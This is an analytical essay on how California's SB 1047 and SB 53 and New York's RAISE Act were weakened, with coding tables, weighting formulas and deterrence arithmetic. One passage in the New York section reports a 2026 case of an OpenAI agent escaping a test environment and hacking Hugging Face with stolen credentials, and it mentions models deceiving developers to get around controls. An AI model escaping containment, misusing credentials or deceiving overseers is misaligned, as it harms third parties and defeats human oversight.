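A strict coder could record five weakenings here and a lenient coder could record none, without either misreading the text. They would disagree about how likely the scenarios are and how well the old wording would have worked. Publishing each scenario beside its code lets readers identify which of these judgments they reject.

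The totals also depend on which draft is the baseline. Compared with the February draft, the final text gained mandatory audits and a duty to publish redacted protocols and audit reports. The audits were already in the June text, so a coder who uses that as the baseline can't count them as a gain.

### Deterrence or prevention

Anthropic told the legislature in July that it would support the bill if lawmakers adopted all the amendments it had proposed. It wanted the bill to rely on deterrence instead of what it called prescriptive enforcement before harm. Each company would write its own protocol and share liability for any catastrophe that resulted from a defect in it. Anthropic argued that developers understand their models better than a new agency would, and that fear of liability would make them use that knowledge.

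Legislators adopted much of this. They made the quality of a company's protocol a factor in whether it had taken reasonable care, though the February bill already included similar factors in the jury instructions that the Division was to propose. But they refused to drop identity checks on large customers of cloud providers or to extend the deadline for reporting incidents from 72 hours to 15 days. In August, Anthropic described the result as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". It thought the benefits now probably outweighed the costs, but wasn't certain.

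Wiener also defended the amendments as "very reasonable" and said that they built on earlier changes for open-source developers (Zeff, 2024, *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote*). Those developers had feared that they would have to be able to shut down copies they no longer controlled. The June committee limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's own control, which is a convincing repair because developers cannot shut down copies on other people's computers.

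Liability is a limited deterrent because a company can't lose more than it has. If a company worth $10 billion risks a catastrophe that would cost $100 billion, it can be made to pay for at most a tenth of the damage. Compensation also comes too late for anyone who dies. The state can impose fines for skipped tests earlier, while the damage is still avoidable.

Consumer Watchdog, which had supported the bill, wrote that it left committee with "a little less teeth" but thought the framework of safeguards and liability was intact. That assessment seems about right. The final text still required protocols, tests before release and yearly audits, and still banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, so the claim that the amendments removed prevention altogether is too strong. The main loss was the fine that would have made a company take these duties seriously before anything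 went wrong.

The views of academic supporters are harder to use as evidence. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, dated 7 August 2024, a week before the amendments, called SB 1047 the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Taken literally, the phrase implies that any weaker bill falls short, but people campaigning for a bill often describe it as modest, and the professors didn't specify which provisions they thought essential.

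### The veto

The Assembly passed the final text 48–16 on 28 August and the Senate passed it 30–9 the next day, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. If every member had voted the same way again, the Senate would have had enough votes to override the veto, but the Assembly would have been six votes short of the 54 it needed.

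Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, so its enacted value is zero, however much protection the final text offered. Suppose, to invent a figure, that the final text kept 70% of the protection in the February version. Recording only 70% would wrongly suggest that Californians got most of that protection, while recording only 0% would wrongly suggest that the amendments removed all of it. A researcher needs to report both numbers, one for the text and one for what became law.

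Leaving vetoed bills out of a study makes compromise look better than it is. If legislators weaken four bills to 60% of their original value and the governor vetoes one, the three that become law average 60%. Counting the vetoed bill as zero lowers the average to 45%, which is closer to what a legislator can expect from making the same concessions.

It is also unclear how much support the concessions won. The Senate had passed an earlier version, with the Division and the "reasonable assurance" standard, by 32 votes to 1, a wider margin than the amended bill received there. But opposition from companies such as Google had grown in the meantime, and the vote might have been closer without the amendments. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that the changes made passage in the Assembly more likely. On 19 August, however, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the added "flexibility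 and clarity" but still objected to the bill's basic design.

The veto alone doesn't show that the concessions were a mistake, since a bill with a 60% chance of being signed still has a 40% chance of failing. The concessions probably didn't reduce Californians' protection that year, because Newsom seems unlikely to have signed a stronger bill. Any harm they did was to later bills. After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to advise on frontier AI, and Wiener introduced SB 53, which relied mainly on disclosure. Comparing SB 53 only with the August text of SB 1047 would miss everything legislators had already conceded by then.

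## California's SB 53: weighting what was lost

The SB 53 that Governor Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 is far stronger than the bill Senator Wiener introduced that January, but clearly weaker than the July version. The provisions lost since July are fairly easy to count but harder to weight by importance, and a simple count treats the end of outside audits and a ban on local AI laws as equal losses.

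### From January to July

The January text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), declared that the legislature intended to pass safeguards for frontier models, perhaps drawing on the work of Newsom's expert group. It put no duties on anyone. By March the bill had two parts, which the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025) describes as protection for whistleblowers and a plan for a public computing cluster. The Senate passed it 37–0 in May.

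The expert group published its final report in June, and on 8 July Wiener amended the bill to follow it. The amended bill required large developers to publish a safety and security protocol, publish a report with each new model, and report serious incidents to the attorney general. It still required much less than SB 1047 had. Each company would choose its own safety standards, and the bill didn't ban the release of dangerous models.

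A week later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection strengthened the bill with Wiener's agreement, according to its 16 July analysis, *SB 53* (2025). Outside auditors would check each year, starting in 2030, whether a company was following its own protocol. Companies would have to report the first time a model reached a danger threshold they had set themselves. The committee also lowered the casualty threshold in the definition of "catastrophic risk" from more than 100 people killed or seriously injured to more than 50. (Damage of over $1 billion also qualifies.) Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) reports that the committee added these requirements despite renewed objections from the industry.

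The new casualty threshold probably strengthened the bill only slightly, since a weapon that could kill 60 people could usually kill 110. The San Francisco Public Press dates this change to 5 September, which would make it a concession to safety during the final cuts. But the July analysis already contains it, so a coder who starts from the text of 17 July can't count it as a gain.

### The September cuts

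The text of 17 July is the best baseline for measuring the cuts, because the San Francisco Public Press found that the bill was at its strongest then. The bill next went to the suspense file, where it stayed until 29 August. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), an official summary of the version printed on 2 September, no longer mentions audits and gives a revenue threshold of $500 million instead of $100 million. Most of the other cuts followed on 5 September.

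Nobody has fully explained the changes. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that they came out of discussions with the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his staff declined to say who had worked on individual edits.

The bill went back to the committee that had strengthened it because the amendments were so substantial, as the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, explains in a hearing transcript, CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2025). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for the hearing on 11 September, lists thirteen ways in which legislators had narrowed the bill since July. The table codes each of them, with the earlier wording taken from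 the July analysis and the final wording from the enacted law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025).

| Change | July text | Enacted text | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Audits | Yearly from 2030 | None | Removed |
| 2. Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million, counting affiliates | Weakened |
| 3. Smaller models | A large developer's duties could extend to them | Only models above 10^26 operations | Weakened |
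| 4. Updating who is covered | The attorney general may do it by regulation | The Department of Technology advises the legislature | Weakened |
| 5. Definitions | Dangerous capabilities include helping a person carry out a cyberattack | Cyberattacks count only without meaningful human oversight | Weakened |
| 6. Exemptions | None of these three | Information already public in similar form, lawful federal activity, falls in share value | Repair |
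| 7. Protocols and release reports | "Specific detail", with results and reasoning | How the company "approaches" each subject, with summaries of results | Weakened |
| 8. Incident reports | Any theft of model weights | Theft that leads to death or injury | Weakened |
| 9. False statements | Any materially false statement | Not if made in good faith and reasonable | Repair |
| 10. Highest fine | $10 million | $1 million | Mixed |
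| 11. Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected | Removed |
| 12. Local laws on catastrophic AI risk | Allowed | Blocked if adopted since January 2025 | Weakened |
| 13. Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state | Weakened |

Ten of the thirteen changes are losses, two are repairs and one is mixed. Some of these codes are debatable, including the one for the public information exemption. The exemption follows the expert group's advice to focus on risks that a model adds beyond those of older technologies such as search engines. But a model can turn scattered papers into a single set of instructions, and a company might argue that the result was already public "in a substantially similar form". If a court agreed, the exemption would seriously weaken the law.

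The fifth change may be among the most important. Suppose a criminal group uses a model to write the code for an attack on a power grid, but people direct the attack throughout. The July definition covered a model that could "conduct or assist in" such an attack. The enacted definition covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with no meaningful human oversight, so a company can leave this scenario out of its assessments of catastrophic risk.

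The change to the revenue threshold may have had little immediate effect. The San Francisco Public Press names only five companies that the law covers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI), all of them large. The change benefits companies that train a very powerful model before they earn much money.

The row for the highest fine is the most misleading, because the July bill had four different limits, depending on what the company knew and how much danger it created. The apparent loss of 90% compares only the highest of those limits, $10 million, with the final maximum of $1 million.

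| Violation | July limit | Enacted limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unknowing, with no serious danger | $10,000, and no fine if the company fixes a first violation within 30 days | $1 million |
| Knowing but with no serious danger, or unknowing but dangerous | $100,000 | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Knowing and dangerous, repeated | $10 million | $1 million |

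The limit fell only for repeated, knowing and dangerous violations. For the least serious kind it rose a hundredfold, although the fine must still depend on the severity of the violation. Three industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, complained that a company could now face a $1 million fine for a paperwork error, and asked for 60 days to correct mistakes. (How fines of this size affect companies is a question for the New York case.)

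### What the list leaves out

Even this list omits the duty to report when a model first reaches a danger threshold, which would have warned the state before anyone was hurt but which legislators dropped. It also includes the loss of whistleblower protection only for contractors, though most employees lost some as well. The July text protected employees in general, while the enacted text protects only those responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team can still rely on California's general whistleblower law to report a violation, but is less clearly protected when reporting a danger that breaks no law.

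Some gains are missing too. Under the July text, a company with less than $100 million in revenue had no duties as an AI developer, however powerful its model. The enacted law requires every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, publish basic facts about each model and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk, but the law's own fines apply only to large frontier developers.

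The enacted text also requires large developers to review their frameworks (the new name for the protocols) every year. It explicitly requires them to "comply with" the frameworks, where the July text used "implement".

An official summary can also describe provisions that aren't in the bill. According to the opening of the 2 September summary, SB 53 requires operators of computing clusters to collect information about their customers. SB 1047 contained such a rule, but neither the July text nor the enacted text of SB 53 contains it.

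### The theft of model weights

The eighth change concerns the theft of a model's weights. Anyone who has them can run the model without the company's permission. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, told the San Francisco Public Press that a thief who fully controls a stolen model can train its safeguards away.

Suppose thieves copy a company's model weights on 1 March and the company finds out on 3 March. The July text would have required the company to tell the attorney general by 18 March. The enacted text requires a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury. If the thieves use the model in an attack that injures people in November, the company has 15 days to report the theft after discovering that it led to those injuries.

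The law also has a faster rule requiring a company to warn the authorities within 24 hours if a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. That deadline would be ideal for the theft of a model, but a theft only becomes a critical safety incident once someone has died or been hurt, so on a literal reading the rule can't prevent the first injury.

The law seems to have been drafted in haste. Its whistleblower section also counts thefts that cause property damage as critical safety incidents, but the definition that governs reports to the state leaves them out. If the difference was deliberate, its purpose is unclear.

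There was a reasonable case for narrowing the July wording, because it covered any "unauthorized access" to the weights, which might include an employee opening a file without the right permission. But legislators could have fixed this by limiting the duty to cases where someone copied the weights or gained the ability to copy them. By the test used for SB 1047, the change is a weakening because this narrower fix was available.

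Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute said the theft of model weights should be a "huge red flag" because it makes the whole model insecure. Some companies would report a theft anyway, if only to get help from the police, so the change matters most for a company that would prefer to keep it secret.

### Three ways to choose weights

The retained value of a law can be estimated by giving each provision a weight:

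V = (w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ) / (w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ)

Here *b* is a provision's strength in the baseline, *f* is its strength in the final text, and *w* is its weight, the amount of risk it would remove at full strength. A dropped provision has *f* = 0, and an added one has *b* = 0. If the additions are large enough, V can exceed 100%.

The simplest method is to give every provision the same weight. This requires no opinion about AI risk, but the result depends on how the text is divided into provisions. The committee's list, for example, groups all the narrowed definitions, including the one on cyberattacks, as one change. Equal weights are best used as a check on the other methods.

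A second method is to ask experts how much risk would fall if legislators restored a lost provision, such as the yearly audits that were to start in 2030. Experts who are asked only how important audits are will tend to rate audits in general, not the effect of restoring this requirement. They can answer by dividing 100 points among the lost provisions, first on their own and then again after seeing one another's reasons. The researcher should publish the spread of answers as well as the median.

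Expert agreement that a measure is good doesn't show how much weight to give it. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett and colleagues asked 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society about 50 practices for developers, and 51 replied. They found that 98% somewhat or strongly agreed that developers should commission third-party audits of their models. Agreement was just as high for four other practices, including risk assessments before release. This is good evidence that the experts would regret losing audits, but it can't show whether they would give up audits to keep something else.

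The third method derives the weights from the steps between a hazard and the harm. For a stolen model, the thieves must get the weights, keep them without anyone stopping them, remove the safeguards and carry out an attack. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a theft is 2% and the chance that a theft leads to a catastrophe is 10%. The risk from theft is then:

2% × 10% = 0.2% a year

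If an early report let the authorities stop a quarter of these attacks, the risk would fall from 0.2% to 0.15%. If all catastrophic risks from AI total 1% a year, the July rule on theft would remove 5% of that total. The enacted rule would remove almost nothing, because the report comes after the first injuries, although it might help prevent a second attack.

This method lets readers see which assumption they reject, but it can miss the effects of a provision that touches many paths at once. Audits might reduce the risk on every path slightly, and a researcher who studies one path at a time can easily overlook that. Nobody has good figures for most of the steps either, so the weights may look more scientific than they are.

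### When provisions depend on each other

The formula adds up the provisions as if each worked independently of the others. This is a poor assumption for SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. A published framework reduces risk only if someone can check whether the company follows it. The committee made this argument for audits in July, when it compared unaudited companies to students who grade their own exams.

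Under the enacted law, fewer people can check whether companies comply. Companies may remove trade secrets and other sensitive information from the documents they publish, and the San Francisco Public Press notes that the law gives officials no power to review what was removed. The July text didn't give officials that power either, but it gave auditors access to everything a company had produced to comply with the law. The attorney general can still sue. In August, the Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) reported that the state's Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and $2 million a year to handle reports, investigate and enforce the July version, and that it could not do this without new money.

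Suppose disclosure alone is worth 10 points, audits alone are worth nothing because auditors have no framework to check, and the two together are worth 30. Dropping the audits loses 20 points, while dropping disclosure loses all 30. If a researcher uses these losses as weights, the weights add up to 50, which is more than the 30 points the whole package was worth.

One standard solution, the Shapley value, averages what a provision adds over every order in which legislators might have introduced the provisions. Audits add 0 if they come first and 20 if they come second, an average of 10. Disclosure adds 10 or 30, an average of 20. These weights correctly add up to 30. But California kept disclosure and dropped the audits, which lowers the score by 20 points, twice the Shapley weight for audits. The method is good for dividing credit among provisions but can misstate the loss from a particular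 cut.

The opposite problem arises when two provisions do the same job. Auditors and contractors were both outsiders who could have revealed that a company was ignoring its framework. Suppose that each would have exposed half of all such cases, independently of the other. Together they would have exposed:

1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 75%

Removing only one of them would have lowered this from 75% to 50%. A researcher who measured each cut separately would add two losses of 25 points and report a loss of 50. But legislators removed both, which lowered the figure to zero, a loss of 75 points. Measuring cuts separately can therefore greatly understate the damage they do together.

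The best remedy is to compare the two complete texts in a few detailed scenarios and use the provision weights only to explain the difference. This takes more work and makes the result harder for others to check.

### A worked example

This example uses five provisions. Every number in it is illustrative, including the share of each provision that the enacted law keeps.

Both sets of weights apply to the same two texts. The first fits someone who worries mainly about misuse, such as terrorists building a weapon with a stolen model. The second fits someone who worries mainly that a company will lose control of a model it uses internally.

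| Provision | Share kept | Equal weights | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frameworks and release reports | 70% | 20 | 25 | 20 |
| Audits | 0% | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Reports of stolen weights | 0% | 20 | 45 | 5 |
| Assessments of internal use | 50% | 20 | 5 | 35 |
| Whistleblower protection | 60% | 20 | 10 | 25 |

For the person worried about misuse, the retained value is:

(25 × 0.7 + 15 × 0 + 45 × 0 + 5 × 0.5 + 10 × 0.6) / 100 = 26%

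The same calculation gives 47% for loss of control and 36% for equal weights. The first person can say that California lost about three quarters of the July bill's protection, and the second can say that it kept nearly half, even though they agree on what the law says.

Under a more generous reading of the provisions, the enacted law keeps 90% of the value of frameworks and release reports instead of 70%. This raises the result by five points for misuse and four for loss of control. The choice between the two views has a larger effect, about 20 points.

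The first of two further adjustments accounts for the missing checks. Suppose frameworks, release reports and assessments of internal use deliver only two thirds of their value without an auditor. The retained value then falls to 19% for misuse and 36% for loss of control. This adjustment is fair only if the weight given to audits excludes their effect on the other provisions. Otherwise, it counts the same loss twice.

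The second adjustment is for time. The July text would not have required audits until 2030, so dropping them makes no difference before then. For the years before 2030, a researcher should exclude audits from both texts and skip the adjustment for missing checks.

| Method | Equal weights | Misuse | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple addition | 36% | 26% | 47% |
| Adjusted for missing checks | 28% | 19% | 36% |
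| Years before 2030 only | 45% | 31% | 55% |

Someone who expects the most dangerous models to arrive before 2030 should therefore care much less about the audits than most of the bill's supporters seemed to. The counterargument is that legislators delayed the audits to give a new industry of AI auditors time to grow. Without an upcoming legal duty, fewer firms will prepare, and a later law may need the same delay again.

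The calculation also leaves out the gains. If the new duties for smaller developers are worth five points, every figure in the first row rises by five. The duties could be worth more if a small company builds a dangerous model, but their value is doubtful as long as the act sets no fine for ignoring them.

No provision kept more than 70% of its value, so without gains, simple addition can't produce a retained value above 70%, whatever the weights. Below that limit, the result depends mostly on which danger a person fears. A researcher should publish the result for each view rather than an average. The average of the two views here is 36%, which happens to match the figure for equal weights, but neither person would accept it.

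## New York's RAISE Act: smaller penalties and deterrence

New York's replacement for the RAISE Act cut the maximum fines tenfold, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The effect on safety depends on how much it costs a company to obey the law and what else the company would lose if the state caught it breaking the law. The size of the cut also depends on which earlier version is used as the baseline, because legislators had already rewritten the fines once, and that change probably reduced them more for the largest developers.

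### Three texts and an opening offer

AGORA dates the Assembly's version of the bill to 5 March 2025, and the New York State Senate printed its own version three weeks later. The Senate text allowed fines of up to 5% of what a developer had spent on computing power to train its frontier models for a first violation, and up to 15% for later ones. It also required annual independent audits and protected employees and contractors who reported serious dangers, even if the company had broken no law. If a company had arranged its subsidiaries to escape liability, a court could have made the whole group pay.

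The text that passed in June had none of these provisions. The law firm Cooley's comparison, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), lists the audits and the whistleblower section among the provisions that the 2026 amendment removed. A coder who relied on it would wrongly attribute these cuts to the governor instead of the legislature.

In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed a complete rewrite of the RAISE Act. Her text was nearly a word-for-word copy of California's SB 53, according to unnamed sources in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*. City & State New York's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that talks seemed to reach a stalemate because she treated the rewrite as her best offer.

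Legislators then won back several points. Companies would have 72 hours, instead of 15 days, to report a critical safety incident once they reasonably believed one had occurred. They would have to describe "in detail" how they "handle" risks, whereas California asks how they "approach" risks. The state would also set up a new office. The higher fine for repeat violations was probably another concession, since California's law caps every fine at $1 million.

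The sponsors, Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly member Alex Bores, compared the deal with California's law. Their press release, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), lists where New York's law goes further but omits that only California's has a section protecting whistleblowers. The deal looks much worse when compared with the June bill. The last column of the table shows the change from that bill to the final text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*.

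| Subject | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Replacement, March 2026 | Change since June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing power for frontier models | The same | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Mostly a loss |
| Deploying a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Banned | Banned | No ban | Loss |
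| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, if the incident shows an increased risk | The same | Within 72 hours, but mostly only after harm | Loss |
| Test records | Detailed enough for others to repeat the tests | The same | Published summaries | Loss |
| State access to the full safety plan | On request | On request, with few redactions | No right of access, but the office may write a rule | Loss |
| Yearly audit | Yes | No | No | None |
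| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | No | None |
| Maximum fine, first and later violations | 5% and 15% of spending on training compute | $10 million and $30 million | $1 million and $3 million | Loss |
| Clause on court orders | Yes | Yes | No | Loss, unless other laws fill the gap |
| Risks from a company's own use of its models | The deployment ban applies | The deployment ban applies | Confidential summaries, normally every three months | Mixed |
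| Dedicated office | No | No | Yes, with power to write rules | Gain |
| Registration and fees | No | No | Yes | Gain |

The revenue test, like California's, exempts developers with little revenue, a group that City & State New York says generally includes those in China. Some changes to the June bill give the state more capacity. Large developers must disclose their owners to an office within the Department of Financial Services and pay the office's running costs. The office may also add reporting requirements without new legislation, a power that California's agency lacks.

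The loss of early reporting is serious but not complete. The final text still requires a report, even if no harm has occurred, when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The other reportable incidents involve death, injury or huge property damage.

In July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and used stolen credentials to hack another AI company, Hugging Face, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The case shows how the two versions of the act differ, although neither was in force at the time. The June text covered unrequested autonomous behavior and the failure of technical controls, so OpenAI would probably have had three days to report the incident. Under the final text, the company could argue that nobody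 was hurt and that the agent hadn't deceived it in the required sense.

The stricter June text seems to have been in force for eight days. It was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, 90 days after Hochul signed it. She signed the replacement on 27 March, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### What a 95% match measures

The San Francisco Public Press reports that the provisions New York took from California match California's text by about 95%. The article doesn't explain whether this figure is based on words, lines or something else.

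The 95% figure covers only the provisions New York copied from California, and passages chosen because they were copied will closely match the original. It doesn't mean that 95% of New York's law came from California. The sections on registration and fees have no Californian counterpart.

Two texts that match by 95% can also differ in important ways. Replacing "fifteen days" with "seventy-two hours" changes very few words but gives the state almost two weeks of extra warning. A small change to the incident definitions had the opposite effect. The San Francisco Public Press found that New York had to copy only 12 lines to turn an early-warning system into one that mostly records harm afterwards.

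Measuring dilution requires comparing the final law with the June bill, which the 95% figure does not do. If SB 53 had been stricter than the June bill, copying it would have strengthened New York's law and produced the same 95%. The figure is evidence of copying, but Gounardes gave better evidence when he confirmed that Hochul's office had insisted on California's approach.

### When a fine changes a decision

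The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). He assumed that offenders weigh what they gain against the punishment, multiplied by the chance of suffering it. A company that thinks this way complies when:

p × (F + R) > C

Here *p* is the chance that the state catches and penalizes the company, *F* is the fine, *R* is everything else the company loses when that happens, such as customers, and *C* is the cost of complying.

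Suppose a good system for detecting and reporting incidents costs $500,000 a year, and a company without one has a 10% chance of receiving the maximum fine. Under the June text, the expected fine is $1 million, so the company saves money by complying. Under the final text, the expected fine is $100,000, so a company facing no other consequences would save $400,000 by not complying.

With a 10% chance of a fine, the cut changes whether the company complies only when a duty costs between $100,000 and $1 million. The company will comply with a cheaper duty under either text, and neither fine is large enough to make it comply with a more expensive one.

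These are maximum fines, and both texts tie the actual fine to the severity of the violation. If a judge would have fined a company $300,000 for a late report under the June text, the lower cap makes no difference. It matters only for violations that would have drawn a fine above $1 million, presumably the most dangerous ones.

This makes it hard to see the lower penalty cap as fixing a flaw in the bill. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes Hochul's approval message, in which she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". That was a good reason to write clearer duties but a poor reason to lower the cap, because a judge could already be lenient with a company that had misread a vague duty.

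Economists who build on Becker's work often set the ideal fine at the harm a violation causes divided by the chance of catching it. If hiding an incident causes $5 million of expected harm and the state catches one offender in ten, the fine should be $50 million. At that detection rate, a $1 million cap is high enough only for violations that cause $100,000 of harm or less.

### Certainty, severity and corporate fines

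In Becker's formula, halving the fine and halving the chance of paying it have the same effect on a risk-neutral company. Research on ordinary crime suggests that the chance matters more. Criminologist Daniel Nagin's review *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) found much stronger evidence that people respond to the likelihood of getting caught than that they respond to the length of the sentence.

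This may not apply to AI developers. A large company employs lawyers who know exactly what the law allows, while few burglars know the maximum sentence for burglary. Cutting a fine until breaking the law is cheaper than obeying it is also different from adding years to an already long prison term.

There is less research on companies, but it is more relevant. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward studied water pollution from American pulp and paper mills in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005). They found that one additional fine reduced violations across the state by about two thirds in the following year, mainly because other mills concluded that the regulator was serious. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. This suggests that New York's willingness to impose an early fine could matter more than the maximum penalty. But regulators had regular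 data on what the mills discharged, and nobody has a comparable measure of whether an AI company is following its safety plan.

*What Works?* (2016), by Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues, combined many studies of corporate crime. It found that punishment alone had no consistent effect, while combinations of measures, such as inspections with penalties, worked better. This is some support for New York's new office, and stronger support for the audits proposed in the first draft.

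A very small fine can also increase the behavior it penalizes. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini describe Israeli day-care centers that began to fine parents for collecting their children late. More parents then came late, apparently because they saw lateness as something they could pay for. Companies may respond differently from parents, but executives could come to regard $1 million as the price of keeping an incident quiet.

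### Two companies under four caps

Fines are easier to judge against a particular duty. Suppose one company has $500 million in revenue and has spent $200 million on computing power for its frontier models, while another has $50 billion in revenue and has spent $5 billion. (The smaller company would need slightly more revenue to count as a large frontier developer.) Each must decide whether to delay a release by a month to fix a safety problem. The delay would cost the first company $4 million and the second $400 million.

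The table gives the maximum fine for a first violation and how likely that fine must be to make the delay worthwhile, ignoring all other losses. It treats each law as requiring the delay, although the final New York text would require it only if the company's own safety framework did.

| Text | Smaller company's maximum fine | Chance needed | Larger company's maximum fine | Chance needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
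| New York, March 2025 | $10 million | 40% | $250 million | Over 100% |
| New York, June 2025 | $10 million | 40% | $10 million | Over 100% |
| New York, March 2026 | $1 million | Over 100% | $1 million | Over 100% |
| EU, 3% of turnover | About $15 million | 27% | $1.5 billion | 27% |

The EU's maximum is the higher of 3% and €15 million, so the smaller company's figure would in practice be slightly higher.

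Legislators cut the larger company's maximum fine by a factor of 25 when they replaced the percentage with a fixed sum, and the 2026 replacement then cut it by another factor of ten. A researcher who starts from the June text will miss the first, larger cut. The first change did not affect the smaller company's maximum, and it doubled the maximum from $5 million to $10 million for a company that had spent only $100 million on computing power.

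In Becker's formula, a company compares the fine with the cost of complying, so a $10 million fine can be enough to make even a huge company file a report that costs $500,000. Critics often compare fines with revenue instead. The larger company earns $1 million in about ten minutes and $10 million in less than two hours, so both fines look absurdly small by that measure. Company size still matters because some duties cost a bigger company more, above all the duty to delay or cancel a release. A percentage cap grows with the company, which is why the EU's cap requires the same 27% chance of a fine in both cases.

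The claims that the cut removed the deterrent and that the original fine was already too small for the largest companies are both partly true. The June fine could never have made the larger company delay a profitable model, but it could have made the company publish documents and report incidents. Because the final text dropped the deployment ban, most of the remaining duties are like these, which cost less to meet and for which the difference between a $10 million and a $1 million fine matters most.

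Incident reports may be an exception. The paperwork is minor, but a report can lead to an investigation or a lawsuit. The state must keep these reports out of public records, which makes honest reporting less risky. Even so, if a company expects to lose $50 million once officials learn of a serious incident, a fine of either size won't persuade it to report unless it thinks the state will find out anyway.

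### How much likelier enforcement must become

If the fine is the only thing that deters a company, a tenfold cut in the fine weakens deterrence unless the chance of being fined rises tenfold. A 3% chance under the June text would have to become 30%. If the chance would have been above 10%, no increase could make up for the cut, because the chance can't exceed 100%.

Other losses change this a great deal. If they occur whenever the state penalizes the company, enforcement must become likelier by a factor of:

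(10 + R) / (1 + R)

Here *R* is in millions of dollars.

| Other losses when the state penalizes the company | Increase needed in the chance of enforcement |
|---|---|
| None | 10 times |
| $5 million | 2.5 times |
| $20 million | 1.4 times |
| $100 million | 1.1 times |

The smaller fine weakens deterrence most for companies that would lose little else over a safety violation. It makes little difference to a company that would also lose a $100 million contract.

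New York has taken steps that could make enforcement more likely. The state budgeted $10.4 million to implement the act, according to Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ*. Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit for AI cases on 17 November 2026, and Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) reports that the unit will lead her office's enforcement of the RAISE Act. Her office has also asked workers at AI companies to report dangerous conduct through a confidential portal, as Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* explains. The portal may make up for a little of what was lost when legislators dropped the whistleblower section, but it can't protect workers from being fired.

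Other changes make violations harder to find or punish. The state lost its right to see safety plans with few redactions, and companies no longer have to keep records detailed enough for an outsider to repeat their tests. The new office can't impose the main fines itself. It must consider passing incident reports to the attorney general, who decides whether to sue. Her unit was still hiring lawyers in late November, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026).

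The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so there is no record yet for estimating *p*. Raising *p* by a factor of 1.4 seems achievable with a dedicated office and a specialist unit, but a tenfold increase would be surprising.

### Counting violations

The final text allows up to $3 million "per subsequent violation", so the total depends on how a court counts violations. The act doesn't specify whether a violation is "subsequent" merely because it comes later, or only if it follows an earlier penalty. On the first reading, a company that fails to send four quarterly risk summaries could owe $1 million for the first and $3 million for each of the other three, or $10 million in all. The June text allowed up to $10 million for a single violation and $100 million for four.

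Even if New York counted violations generously, its fines would not come close to the EU's. The state would have to prove about 500 violations to reach the EU's $1.5 billion maximum for the larger company.

The act prohibits large developers from operating a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement. The separate penalty for this failure to register is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a full year, plus any unpaid fees. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how officials would act against companies that fail to register.

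### Court orders, reputation and lawsuits

An order to stop can deter a very large company much more than a fine. If a court blocks a dangerous release in time, the company loses the profit it expected from the release, however large. The June text combined the deployment ban with a power to seek such orders, which would probably have deterred the largest developers more than the $10 million fine.

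The final text has no clause on court orders, but it preserves remedies under existing law. New York's Executive Law already lets the attorney general ask a court to stop repeated or persistent illegality in a business, so the missing clause matters mainly for isolated violations. The missing ban is harder to replace, because courts can only enforce existing duties. Under the act, a release is now illegal mainly if it violates the company's own safety framework, and the company can rewrite that framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

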